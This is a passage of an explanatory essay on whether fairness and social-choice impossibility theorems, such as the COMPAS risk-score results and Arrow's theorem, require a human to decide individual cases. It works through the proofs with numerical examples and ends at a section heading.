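# Do impossibility theorems justify keeping a human in the decision loop?

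## The argument that impossibility results require human deciders

An impossibility theorem is a proof that no procedure of a given kind can meet all of a given set of conditions at once. Mathematicians, economists and computer scientists have proved such theorems about predicting risk fairly across groups, combining many people's rankings into one, and checking what a computer program will do. Some writers on artificial intelligence conclude from these theorems that certain decisions must stay with people. This arrangement is usually called a human in the loop, a term that covers any set-up that gives a person a required part in a decision a machine could make.

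### A bail case

The best-known example comes from Broward County, Florida, where judges used a commercial tool called COMPAS at bail hearings. COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to be arrested again. In 2016 the news outlet ProPublica looked at the defendants whom the police did not arrest again, and reported that COMPAS had labeled black people in this group high-risk at twice the rate of white people. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest whatever the defendant's race.

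In a 2019 interactive article for MIT Technology Review, Karen Hao and Jonathan Stray let readers try to satisfy both sides by changing the threshold score at which the court would jail a defendant. At the tool's default threshold, the court would jail 16% of the black defendants who were not later rearrested and 7% of the white ones. Readers can bring both figures to about 9% by setting the threshold between 6 and 7 for white defendants and between 8 and 9 for black defendants. But then the court jails a white defendant with a score of 7 and releases a black defendant with the same score, although the two pose the same risk. No choice of thresholds solves both problems, because the police had rearrested 52% of the black defendants in the data and 39% of the white ones. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved more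 generally that unless prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates (the share of a group that has the outcome), no score can mean the same thing in every group and also spread its errors evenly.

Lawyers have come close to arguing in court that a judge must decide because a machine cannot be fair. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* (Raghavan, 2024) describes a brief to the Pennsylvania Supreme Court that opposed risk-assessment tools in Philadelphia's bail system, partly on the ground that no technical method can reconcile the competing measures of racial fairness. Removing the tools would leave judges to decide without them. Raghavan, who helped prove the theorem, thinks the inference fails because the problem lies "with the very act of predicting risk", whoever does the predicting.

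### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. No procedure meets every condition on a certain list, though each condition is reasonable.
2. A machine can only follow a procedure.
3. So a choice remains, about which condition to give up, that no machine can make.
4. So a person must decide.

People often overstate step 1, the theorem itself. An impossibility theorem shows that no procedure can meet every condition on a list. It doesn't rule out procedures that meet all the conditions but one, or that meet all of them to a slightly lower standard, and some of those may be acceptable. Arrow's theorem, for instance, shows that any method of turning several people's rankings into one must break at least one of a few modest conditions. Countries still hold elections, and *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that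 a huge literature explores what becomes possible when one weakens Arrow's conditions. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) surveyed dozens of impossibility theorems and found that some are too specific, or rest on too many implicit assumptions, to apply widely.

The same goes for fairness. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes experiments by Bell and colleagues on 18 real datasets. When they allowed small gaps between groups instead of requiring none, they found many models that approximately satisfied measures that conflict in theory. Whether this is possible depends on the data. Raghavan points out that the theorem also has an approximate version, under which a score can come close to meeting all the conditions only where prediction is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. Neither was true in Broward County, so whoever set the threshold there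 faced a real choice. The trade-off might be milder for a designer working with more similar groups.

Step 2 is harmless so long as "procedure" covers learned models and random draws as well as written rules. Step 3 goes wrong by inferring that no machine can choose which condition to drop from the fact that some condition must be dropped. A program could choose by tossing a coin or following a ranking that somebody typed in. COMPAS's default cutoff already leans towards releasing people whom the police later rearrest and away from jailing people needlessly. The program lacks a good reason for dropping one condition rather than another, but the theorem doesn't give anyone such a reason. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) traces this gap to the statistical criteria, which leave open whose errors matter and how much harm a mistake does. "No machine can make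 the choice" therefore has to mean something like "no machine has the standing to make it". That may well be true, but it is a claim about authority and needs support from ethics or law.

### The exemption assumption

Step 4 also has a gap. If no procedure can meet the conditions, passing the decision to a person gets around the theorem only if the theorem applies to machines but not to people. Those who make the argument seldom state this premise, the exemption assumption.

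The assumption is false for the fairness theorem, because the proof doesn't depend on how the decisions are made. A judge who rules on a thousand defendants has, for each group, a false positive rate (of the people who would not have offended, the share she jails), a false negative rate (of the people who would have offended, the share she releases) and a positive predictive value (of the people she jails, the share who would have offended). These figures exist even if nobody can calculate them. If the base rates differ between groups and the judge is fallible, the three figures cannot all match across the groups. This is true even if she is wiser and kinder than the tool and knows more about the defendant.

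Specialists have said plainly that the conflict between fairness criteria arises for human deciders too. Kleinberg and colleagues were already considering human expertise in 2016, as one end of a range of ways to judge risk. In RAND's *Algorithms Teach Us Why Equity Is Hard* (2022), the statistician Irineo Cabreros writes that the conflict is the same for a sophisticated cancer-screening algorithm and for a dermatologist examining skin by eye. Hao and Stray add that judges have had to make these trade-offs throughout history.

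The assumption that humans are exempt has to be checked for each theorem. Arrow's theorem applies to any method of combining rankings, including a committee's hand count of paper ballots. Undecidability results prove that no algorithm can correctly answer a certain question about every program. Whether humans are exempt from these results depends on whether human thought can do anything an algorithm cannot, which philosophers have long disputed.

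### Three jobs for a person

Even if a person must settle the trade-off, it matters which person does so and when. A rule-setter chooses in advance which criterion or trade-off the procedure will follow. In the bail example, a legislature or court administration might set the line. A case decider, such as the judge at the bail hearing, decides each case with or without machine advice. A reviewer checks the machine's decisions or recommendations and may override them.

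The claim that someone must choose the trade-off supports having a human set the rule. That person can choose once, in writing, and a machine can then apply the choice to every defendant. Hao and Stray claim only this much when they write that a human first has to decide where the high-risk line should lie. Brookings' *Fairness in machine learning* similarly says that because the fairness criteria conflict, a system's human designers have to pick one, ideally before release and with users' help. Neither text argues that the conflict requires a person to rule on each case.

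Even if humans should set the rules, a separate argument is needed to show that they should also decide individual cases, and the fairness theorem is poorly suited to providing one. Error rates are measured across many decisions, so a judge deciding one case cannot equalise false positive rates. Only someone who sets policy for all the cases can do that. If each judge balances the competing criteria differently, similar defendants may be held to different standards. *The Specification Trap* (2025) considers three ways to act when values conflict: applying a hidden weighting, breaking ties arbitrarily, and deferring to human judgment on every decision. It rejects all three, the last because it does not scale and because each decision still requires a step from facts to values.

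Each time a reviewer overrides a recommendation, the error rates of the whole process shift slightly. A reviewer who overrides enough of them changes the trade-off that the rule-setter chose, quite possibly without noticing.

### Escaping a trade-off and leaving it unrecorded

One can escape an impossibility theorem by changing a fact on which its proof depends. For fair prediction, that means predicting perfectly or making the base rates equal. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* explores the second route. People respond to the incentives that a classification creates, so a designer could in principle choose incentives that bring every group to the same rate. But members of different groups who receive the same classification must then face different rewards or penalties. As Raghavan summarises Ben Green's *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021), Green finds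 the focus on individual decisions too narrow and wants institutions to acknowledge and remedy existing injustices. Other scholars whom Raghavan discusses would keep the predictions but change their use, so that a high-risk label brings support instead of jail, which would leave the disparities in place but make them less harmful.

Changing the decider does none of this, but it can make the trade-off harder to see. An auditor can compute the tool's error rates, whereas a judge who never names a criterion leaves no record of which one was sacrificed. Some proposed systems would also obscure the trade-off by design, such as the classifiers Raghavan describes that pass certain cases to a person. Such a classifier can in theory satisfy every fairness condition on the cases it keeps, so an audit of the machine alone would find no violation, even though the theorem still applies to the whole process,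 including the human decisions.

Machines can also hide trade-offs. Hao and Stray concede that judges may be opaque about how they choose between notions of fairness, but observe that people can contest a judge's decision, whereas COMPAS was a trade secret. Arriagada-Bruneau (2026), in *Bias in the Machine*, warns that where no institution takes charge of such choices, people make them "implicitly and inconsistently, often by default". *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) proposes documenting both the fairness measure and the reasons for choosing it. Few rule-setters seem to do so. Bambauer and Zarsky (2025), in *Fair-Enough AI*, find that AI policy documents offer little guidance on choosing between versions of fairness, and that many criticize a tool for one kind of unfairness without addressing whether the fix would worsen another.

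### Who makes the argument

A 2026 series by Pentera, a security company, makes a strong form of the argument. The series is a useful example but has no special authority on the mathematics. After discussing theorems from Gödel to Arrow, Pentera concludes that the human role is foundational "because the math leaves us no choice". But the jobs it reserves for people are choosing the question, the axioms and the objective, weighing the trade-offs, interpreting the answer and deciding when it is good enough. Most of this work is setting rules, with some review at the end, and none of it requires a person to decide each case.

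Pentera also discusses the most famous defence of the exemption assumption. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that people can see the truth of certain sentences that a formal system cannot prove, and concluded that the mind is not a machine. Critics such as Hilary Putnam and Solomon Feferman objected that this presupposes people know their own reasoning to be consistent, which a consistent formal system cannot prove about itself. Pentera declines to rely on Lucas and Penrose and allows that humans may "inherit the same ceiling". It relies instead on the observation that people switch frameworks and revise their axioms. This is an empirical claim about people and present-day machines, and none of the theorems in the series proves it.

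Academic versions of the argument add important qualifications. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) begins with Gödel and Turing and ends by calling human judgment "an ineliminable structural requirement" for AI systems that serve human purposes. Its central proof supposes that two runs of a system leave identical internal records, but the system has drifted from its goal in only one of them. A monitor that reads only the record must return the same verdict on both, so it gets one wrong. The everyday example is a bibliography, where no checker can tell a genuine reference from a well-made fake by reading only the paper that cites it.

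The monitor needs information from outside the record, and a program that searches the literature can supply it. A human checker who reads only the paper lacks that information too. The human role in Li and colleagues' argument comes instead from their starting assumption that some person or institution has the authority to set the system's goal. They call the question of who may revise that goal a normative one. They separate this authority from checking, which they would largely automate once designers have validated the checks, and from final sign-off, which they assign to a person where the governing rules require someone answerable. They also warn that human checks can fail. Their conclusion therefore supports keeping the role of whoever sets the goal, but it supports having a person decide individual cases only where some other rule already requires one.

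Peter Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) also proposes asking humans for help, but it starts from different theorems. They come from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, and show that no complete ranking of such outcomes respects several strong moral intuitions at once. Eckersley infers that high-stakes systems should carry explicit uncertainty about their objectives. Under one of his rules, the system acts when its best option leads by a clear margin and otherwise asks for supervision. But supervision is one of six responses he lists for when no option is clearly best, including doing nothing and choosing at random, and he calls none of them ideal. He also rejects the exemption assumption, writing that the same conflicts appear in the choices of human supervisors, who often miss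 important ethical principles. He distinguishes rigid deciders from uncertain ones, and humans can be either, so his warning covers rigidly rule-based bureaucracies as much as software.

Other writers start from impossibility results but do not conclude that a human should decide each case. *Mission Impossible* (Habib, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows that where groups hold incompatible moral judgments about the same act, no single policy for a language model can satisfy all of them. It calls for explicit governance of the disagreement and for tests of how a system treats minorities. Arriagada-Bruneau holds that the COMPAS dispute "cannot be resolved by optimising a loss function", meaning by further training towards a numerical target. She wants review bodies with power to decide, written records of the trade-offs accepted and of any dissent, and the option to withdraw a system.

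### What could count as evidence

If the theorems alone do not require a person to decide each case, the question becomes partly empirical and partly legal. A proof can establish which conditions conflict, and a close reading of its assumptions can show whether it applies to human decisions, but it cannot establish which conditions matter most or who may drop one. Controlled experiments can test whether judges with a risk score decide better than judges without one, or better than the score alone, though a volunteer rating fictional defendants has less at stake than a judge.

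Court and agency records cover decisions with real consequences, but they can't show what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Surveys can show whom people want to decide about them and why, which bears on legitimacy but hardly at all on accuracy. Statutes and rulings establish who must sign a decision and who is responsible for mistakes, but experiments or field records are needed to find out whether the person who signs catches any errors.

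## Proofs about fair prediction

ProPublica and Northpointe, the opponents in the COMPAS dispute, used the same records but calculated different rates. ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they were later rearrested, and found racial gaps in both false positives and false negatives. Among rearrested defendants, black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to have been labeled low-risk. Northpointe grouped defendants by risk label, and found that about the same share of high-risk defendants of each race were rearrested.

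Both were right. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) rechecked the figures for 6,150 black and white defendants in Broward County. Black and white defendants with the same score had roughly the same chance of rearrest, as did those labelled high-risk at any cutoff of 4 or above. But the false positive and false negative rates differed by race across the whole range of cutoffs, including 7, which some of ProPublica's critics preferred to ProPublica's cutoff of 4. Chouldechova proved that a pattern of this kind had to occur, and Kleinberg's group proved a closely related theorem at about the same time.

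### Three conditions on a risk score

Kleinberg and colleagues start with a procedure that gives each person a probability of having some outcome, such as a new arrest. They place three conditions on it:

- Calibration: among people who receive a risk of 30%, 30% have the outcome, and likewise for every other score, in each group.
- Balance for the negative class: people without the outcome have the same average score in each group.
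- Balance for the positive class: people with the outcome have the same average score in each group.

The two balance conditions extend the idea of equal false positive and false negative rates to scores. The theorem is that all three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its members without the outcome, and y the average score of its members with the outcome. Calibration requires the whole group's average score to equal p, so (1 − p)x + py = p. The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If one group's base rate is 50% and the other's is 40%, the equations are x = 1 − y and x = ⅔(1 − y). Both hold only if y = 1 and x = 0, so everyone with the outcome must get a score of 100% and everyone else 0%. If the base rates are equal, the two groups have the same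 equation, and a procedure could satisfy all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as a score. Those scores wouldn't help distinguish people with the outcome from people without it.

Prediction in Broward County was far from perfect. Raghavan cites Northpointe's own estimate, which implies that about 70% of the time, COMPAS ranks a defendant who was later arrested again as riskier than one who was not. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

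Better estimates would not have removed the conflict, because the proof holds even when the procedure is given the true risk for every combination of facts about a person. The procedure lacks only information about which people, among those with identical facts, will have the outcome.

### The arithmetic of yes-or-no decisions

A bail hearing ends in a decision, and Chouldechova's theorem covers decisions directly. It comes from counting. Take a group of N people, of whom pN will reoffend. The decider misses a share FNR (the false negative rate) of these and correctly flags the other pN × (1 − FNR). If a share PPV (the positive predictive value) of all flags are correct, then each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate, or FPR:

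FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Two groups can have the same positive predictive value, false negative rate and false positive rate only if their base rates are equal or the decider never flags anyone wrongly, as under perfect prediction.

Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 people in each of two groups. Half of Group A and 40% of Group B will reoffend. In both groups, 60% of the people the tool flags will reoffend (its PPV), and it fails to flag 40% of those who will reoffend (its FNR).

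| | Group A | Group B | Group B after raising its FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 600 | 600 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 240 | 240 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 160 | 240 |
| Wrongly passed over | 200 | 160 | 160 |
| PPV | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| FNR | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| FPR | 40% | 26.7% | 40% |

A high-risk label is equally likely to be right in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of future offenders in each. Yet a person who will not reoffend has a 40% chance of a high-risk label in Group A and a 26.7% chance in Group B. The court could raise Group B's false positive rate to 40%, as in the last column, but it would have to flag 80 more people who will not reoffend and would catch no additional future offenders. A high-risk label in Group B would then be right only half the time.

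Another option is to keep the PPV at 60% in both groups and let the false negative rates differ. Group B's rate would have to fall to 10%, with 360 people correctly flagged and 240 wrongly flagged. That satisfies the identity, but the tool would need to be far better at identifying reoffenders in Group B than it is.

### Putting a judge in the tool's place

If a judge decided all 2,000 cases without the tool, the same table would describe her decisions, with "jailed" in place of "flagged". The derivation used only the number of people, the number jailed and the number who would have reoffended. Raghavan therefore calls the limit mathematical, not computational, and applies it to human deciders too.

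A judge may well be more accurate than a questionnaire because she can see things it misses, such as a defendant's manner or a relative who offers a place to stay. Say her PPV is 80% and her FNR is 20% in both groups. The false positive rates are then 20% in Group A and 13.3% in Group B, so she wrongs far fewer people and the gap halves. But people who would not reoffend are still one and a half times as likely to go to jail in Group A as in Group B. Whenever PPV and FNR match across groups, the ratio of false positive rates depends only on the base rates. With the base rates in Chouldechova's data, 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones, the ratio would be about 1.6, however skilled the decider.

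Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem applies to judges even though they are less mechanical than software. It allows a procedure to treat people with identical features differently, even at random, so it covers an inconsistent judge. It also covers a judge who doesn't put a number on anyone's risk, because it includes yes-or-no decisions as a special case.

In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), the legal scholar Sandra Mayson makes the same point about prediction in general. She argues that every forecast projects the past forward, so an unequal past yields unequal forecasts. Tools draw on digital records and judges on anecdotes and experience, but both tend to use the same factors, such as criminal history. Mayson therefore thinks rejecting tools in favor of judges leaves the disparity in place. She also expects judges to produce larger disparities than tools, though only measurement can settle whether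 they do.

### Dropping a criterion

The theorems would matter less if some of the conflicting conditions had little to do with fairness. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Brian Hedden (2021) considers eleven statistical criteria and argues that fairness requires none of them, except perhaps calibration. In his example, each person receives a random coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to room A or room B, and the task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The obvious method is to report the number on the label as the person's risk and predict heads if it is above 50%. No method could do better, and this one seems fair to everybody in both rooms.

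Suppose room A has 12 people whose coins have a 75% chance of heads and 8 whose coins have a 12.5% chance, while room B has 10 people with 60% coins and 10 with 40% coins. If the coins land exactly in proportion, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. Because room A has more clear-cut cases, its false positive rate is still lower (30% versus 40%), as is its false negative rate (10% versus 40%). The PPVs also differ, at 75% in room A and 60% in room B. Hedden's example therefore counts against Northpointe's favored criterion, equal PPV, as much as against ProPublica's, and calibration is the only criterion the method cannot violate.

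Hedden concedes that rooms are not like races, since nobody has been oppressed for being in room B and the room has no effect on the coin. But he argues that one fair method that breaks a criterion is enough to show that fairness does not require that criterion. In a reply summarized in *People are not coins* (2023), Hertweck and three colleagues argue that morally distinct types of prediction call for different fairness constraints. The coin analogy's weak spot is that a court's data may reflect how the police have treated a group, whereas a coin's label has no such history. But Hedden's claim is only about predictions. He accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness, and that the remedy may lie in how a court acts on the scores, for example by setting different thresholds for different groups.

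Mayson objects to equal error rates for a different reason. They require equal treatment of people who will later behave the same way, but nobody at the hearing knows who those people are. To equalise the rates, a court would probably need a separate threshold for each race, and would then treat people with the same risk differently. Mayson thinks anyone who prefers this should argue openly against predicting crime instead of using a fairness measure to reach that conclusion indirectly.

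In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) argues that calibration concerns what a court should believe about a defendant, whereas fairness usually concerns what the court does. She instead compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives between groups. If a court accepts many needless detentions to avoid one missed offender in one group, but not in the other, it may be giving the groups' interests different weight. Hellman treats a difference in the ratio as a reason to suspect unfairness, but doesn't claim that the difference is itself unfair.

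The result depends on whether the ratio uses numbers of errors or error rates. In the worked example, each group has as many false positives as false negatives, so the ratio of counts is 1 in both groups. Hedden reads the proposal as a ratio of rates, which is 1 in Group A and 0.67 in Group B.

The practical case for equal error rates is that mistakes harm people. Chouldechova models a policy under which a high-risk label adds a fixed penalty, and shows that the gap between two groups' average penalties equals that added penalty times the gap in their chances of getting the label. If a label in the worked example meant 30 days in jail, people who would not reoffend would serve an average of 12 days in Group A and 8 in Group B. Raghavan borrows another argument from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt and colleagues, that a duty to equalise error rates gives institutions a reason to collect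 data that predicts well for every group.

Hedden and Mayson seem right that unequal error rates do not prove a prediction unfair. Chouldechova's model shows why people might object to the results anyway. The disagreement is partly about whether to judge the forecast or the burden it leads to, and a court could reasonably care about both.

None of these arguments depends on who applies the chosen criterion. Separating forecasts from actions does not require a human to decide each case either. Raghavan describes a proof by Reich and Vijaykumar that when a tool supplies the forecast and a judge acts on it, the score can be calibrated and the final decisions can have equal error rates. But the proof only needs the judge to compare the score with a threshold, which a line of code could do.

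### Tolerating small gaps

*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2022) argues that practitioners are usually content with approximate equality. In the worked example, a tolerance of five percentage points is just enough. Suppose the court lowers the cutoff for Group B so that it flags 470 people, 260 correctly and 210 wrongly. Group B's false positive and false negative rates are then both 35% and its PPV is 55.3%, all within five points of Group A's figures. The court flags 50 more people who will not reoffend and 20 more who will. It also applies a stricter standard to Group B, the group with the lower base rate, and many people in that group would resent this.

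To see how often small tolerances help, Bell and colleagues took pairs of base rates from 1% to 99% and counted the combinations of error rates and PPVs that fit Chouldechova's identity. With no tolerance they found 3,640, with almost none where the base rates differed. With a tolerance of ten points they found 199,314. With five points, many combinations remained when the base rates differed by less than 20 points, a range that would include Broward County.

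This doesn't contradict the approximate version of the theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues, which doesn't specify how close the data must be to one of the two exceptions when the tolerance is five points.

But a combination can fit the identity even if no tool that someone could build would achieve it. Bell and colleagues also tested 16 prediction tasks from five real datasets. For each task, they asked whether some list of people would meet the tolerances if 30% of the names on it were wrong. For employment in New York, where base rates by race ran from about 42% to 50%, lists of every length worked. For a German test in Ukraine, with base rates of 27% for rural pupils and 8.6% for urban ones, no list worked. No list worked for a Ukrainian language test either, even though the base rates for the two sexes differed by only 6.4 percentage points.

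The search used the true outcomes, which no court or school has when it decides. A successful search shows that an acceptable list exists, but not that anyone could have drawn it up in advance. A failed search is stronger evidence, because if no list meets the tolerances even when the outcomes are known, neither a judge nor a model will find one without knowing them.

*New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) relaxes the conditions in a different way, replacing calibration with a weaker condition called Spanning, which is compatible with equal error rates even in nontrivial cases. With any of these relaxations, someone must decide how much inequality to accept, but that decision belongs to whoever sets the rules, not to whoever decides individual cases.

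### Changing what a prediction is for

Mayson is among the scholars who think courts should respond to risk with support wherever possible. She also thinks courts should stop making predictions when the data are inadequate. If the law is concerned with serious crime but the records show only who was arrested for any offense, she sees no basis for coercing people based on those records.

Under a supportive policy, the harm shifts to false negatives, who go without help they needed, while false positives may receive unnecessary help. Fairness between groups would then depend more on the false negative rate. Some tools already work this way. Chouldechova mentions the PCRA, which US federal courts use after conviction to direct supervision and reduce risk.

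In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green questions whether even meeting every criterion would be enough. A perfect tool would meet them all, and in the worked example it would jail 500 people from Group A and 400 from Group B with no errors. Green argues that if past oppression caused Group A's higher base rate, the court would be punishing its members for conditions that society imposed on them. He wants reformers to look at what happens before and after the decision. Wider access to education, welfare and housing could narrow the difference in risk beforehand, and courts could detain fewer people afterward, whatever their scores. Green reports that several jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for misdemeanors and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending.

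Only the first kind of reform could escape the theorem, by bringing the base rates together, and that could take decades. Green calls both kinds an escape, but detaining fewer people only lowers the stakes. It may still be the more useful reform, because a legislature can do it now.

These proposals need people with power over budgets and statutes, which the people deciding cases mostly lack. A rule against jailing anyone for a misdemeanor before trial reduces the number of cases a judge has to decide. Human caseworkers might be better than software at offering support, but that would be because of the kind of work it is. A more radical view, which Raghavan attributes to the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt, does not require a human decider either. Harcourt would base punishment only on what people have done, not on what they might do. Either a judge or a fixed schedule of penalties could implement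 that principle.

### Conflict with only one criterion

The theorems so far show conflicts between several fairness criteria, so a rule-setter can avoid the conflict by dropping enough of them. Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, tries to show that even a single criterion conflicts with good overall performance. Than compares a subgroup with everyone else and measures disparity as the ratio of the average harm to each, where harm can be of any kind, such as an error or a delay. A ratio of 1 means equality.

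Than's first theorem assumes that even the best possible rule leaves some cost in the subgroup. Suppose the subgroup is 20% of the population, and the best rule errs on 10% of its members and no one else. The overall error rate is 2%. Because no rule can get the subgroup's rate below 10%, equality requires raising everyone else's to at least 10%, which raises the overall rate to at least 10%. The theorem applies to any decision rule, including a judge's, and to any nonnegative cost.

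The trade-off between accuracy and equal error rates arises only when one group's cases are harder to predict than the other's, which is common but not universal. If the most accurate rule errs on 10% of each group, the error rates are already equal, and neither group has to accept more errors to make them so. Than's conclusion that every rule is "either bad or unfair" is therefore too strong.

The second theorem concerns learning from a limited number of examples. It shows that on the worst yes-or-no task for which a perfect rule exists, a learner's expected ratio of costs is at least 1/4, with a small adjustment to avoid dividing by zero. Than takes this to show that clean data cannot guarantee fairness, but the bound doesn't rule out equality, which is a ratio of 1. A learner who ignored the data and tossed a fair coin for everyone would err equally often in both groups. Than also infers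 that strict fairness can require exponentially many examples, but the bound behind that inference applies to all learners, whether or not they try to be fair. The theorem does establish that no learner, including a judge learning from past cases, can count on low error without some assumption about the task.

The third theorem repeats the first for a restricted family of models. If no model in the family can predict well for the subgroup, equal performance again requires predicting less well for everyone else. A judge could help here by noticing a pattern that these models cannot represent, although a richer model could capture it too. The paper does not establish how large any of these effects are in real applications. It also does not cover settings where today's decisions shape tomorrow's data, as bail decisions do when someone loses a job because they were in jail.

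## Proofs about combining preferences and values

In a legislature or court system, the people who must choose among conflicting fairness criteria usually disagree. An aggregation rule is a method for combining several rankings into one. Around 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, no aggregation rule meets a short list of modest conditions.

### Arrow's theorem

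The Marquis de Condorcet had found the underlying problem in 1785. Suppose a three-member commission must rank three policies. The first member ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two members prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle, and whichever policy the commission adopts, two members would prefer the same alternative.

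Arrow asked whether any other rule would do better. His conditions, in the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) uses, are:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Unanimity (or weak Pareto): if everyone ranks one option above another, the result does too.
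- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose every strict preference carries over into the result, whatever the others want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of any two options in the result depends only on how people rank those two.

By the theorem, no rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three options. Majority voting fails the second, as the commission discovered. The Borda count, which gives each option points for its place on each person's list, always produces a ranking but fails the fifth.

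People first applied the theorem to human institutions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the political scientist William Riker read it as a mathematical proof that populist democracy is impossible. Others reply that it is unreasonable to demand all five conditions. Either way, the theorem raises problems for human institutions such as parliaments, so it is an odd reason to prefer people to machines.

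### How the proof works

One standard proof tracks which groups are decisive, meaning that the result ranks one option above another whenever all the group's members do, whatever everyone else thinks. Unanimity makes the group of all voters decisive, and the proof then shrinks that group to one person.

The proof first shows that a group with power over one pair of options has power over every pair. Suppose a group can get A ranked above B even when everyone else wants the opposite. Let its members rank the options A, B, C, while everyone else puts B first and orders A and C however they like. The result must put A above B, because the group wants this and everyone else opposes it, and B above C, because everyone does. It must therefore put A above C. This holds however the others rank A and C, and under independence the result for that pair depends only on how people rank those two options,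 so the group can always get A ranked above C. Similar arguments cover the remaining pairs.

Next, take any decisive group with at least two members and split it into two parts. Let the first part rank the options A, B, C, the second part B, C, A, and everyone outside the group C, A, B, which is Condorcet's cycle again. Both parts rank B above C, so B is above C in the result. If A is also above C in the result, the first part has prevailed against everyone else and is decisive. If not, C is at least level with A, and since B is above C, B must be above A. Only the second part ranks B above A, so the second part is decisive. Repeating the split eventually leaves a decisive group with one member, who is a dictator.

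The proof mentions rankings and results but not whoever or whatever turns one into the other, so it holds for people and programs alike.

In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a related theorem about dishonest voting. If a rule picks a single winner from people's rankings, and at least three options can win, then either one person's favorite always wins or somebody can sometimes do better by misreporting their ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example uses the Borda count with four candidates, giving 4 points for first place down to 1 for last. One voter ranks them A, B, C, D and two rank them B, A, C, D, so B wins by 11 points to 10. If the first voter falsely puts B last, B drops to 9 points and A wins. An official who hears petitioners faces the same problem, since anyone who has worked out how she weighs their views can exaggerate.

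### Handing the choice to one official

Suppose the commission asks one official to decide. If she is a member of the commission and her own ranking always prevails, she is a dictator in Arrow's sense. The other four conditions then hold, but only because the commission has dropped non-dictatorship. If she is an outsider who always imposes her own ranking, she violates unanimity whenever every member ranks two options in the opposite order from her.

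She might instead weigh the members' rankings against one another. She then acts as an aggregation rule, and the theorem applies to her as it would to a program. For some combination of rankings, she will reach no answer, rank the policies in a cycle, or overrule a unanimous commission, unless she always sides with the same member or lets a third policy affect how she compares two others.

A real official may be inconsistent, treating the same set of rankings differently on Monday and on Friday. Arrow's theorem covers fixed rules, so strictly speaking it does not cover her. But if she is in effect switching between several rules, each of them still breaks at least one of the theorem's conditions, though her inconsistency makes the violation harder to find.

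A legislature may have good reasons to appoint a single official, such as speed or having someone to dismiss when things go wrong, but those reasons don't depend on Arrow's theorem.

### One person with several criteria

A person deciding alone still has to combine criteria, which can conflict in the same pattern as different people's preferences. A university officer with one bursary and three applicants might rank them A, B, C on merit; B, C, A on need; and C, A, B on urgency, meaning how soon each would have to drop out. If she prefers whichever applicant is better on most criteria, she prefers A to B (on merit and urgency), B to C (on merit and need) and C to A (on need and urgency).

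Her decision then depends on the order in which she compares the applicants, because whichever one she leaves until last gets the money. If she compares A with B first, A wins and then loses to C. If she starts with B and C, B wins and then loses to A. A Borda count doesn't help, because all three applicants tie with one first place, one second and one third each.

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, cited experimental evidence that people who choose between options two at a time often produce cycles. He explained the cycles by supposing that people pick whichever option wins on more criteria, and he thought the evidence counted against describing people by any utility function, even approximately. Psychologists still dispute how common true cycles are. Someone who wavers between two consistent rankings can appear to have cyclic preferences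 when researchers pool choices she made at different times.

The philosopher Susan Hurley objected to applying Arrow's theorem to one person's reasoning. Unlike a voter, who can change her mind about a candidate, a criterion such as need ranks a given set of applicants in only one way, so it would make no sense to require a rule that can handle every possible combination of rankings. Hurley's objection blocks Arrow's own theorem for a single choice, but it doesn't remove the cycle in the bursary case, which needs only one combination. Other versions of the theorem apply to a single set of rankings. They replace independence with a requirement that the rule treat any two pairs of options alike if they show the same pattern of rankings. The officer can reject this requirement if she thinks some criteria matter more than others, or that it matters how far apart two applicants are on a criterion.

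Most officers would refuse it. They would notice that B is slightly poorer but C is about to drop out, and weigh these two facts against each other. To do so, an officer needs an exchange rate between criteria, such as how many exam marks are worth a month's delay. Once she has one, a program can apply it, and somebody could have written it down before the applications came in.

### Inconsistent courts

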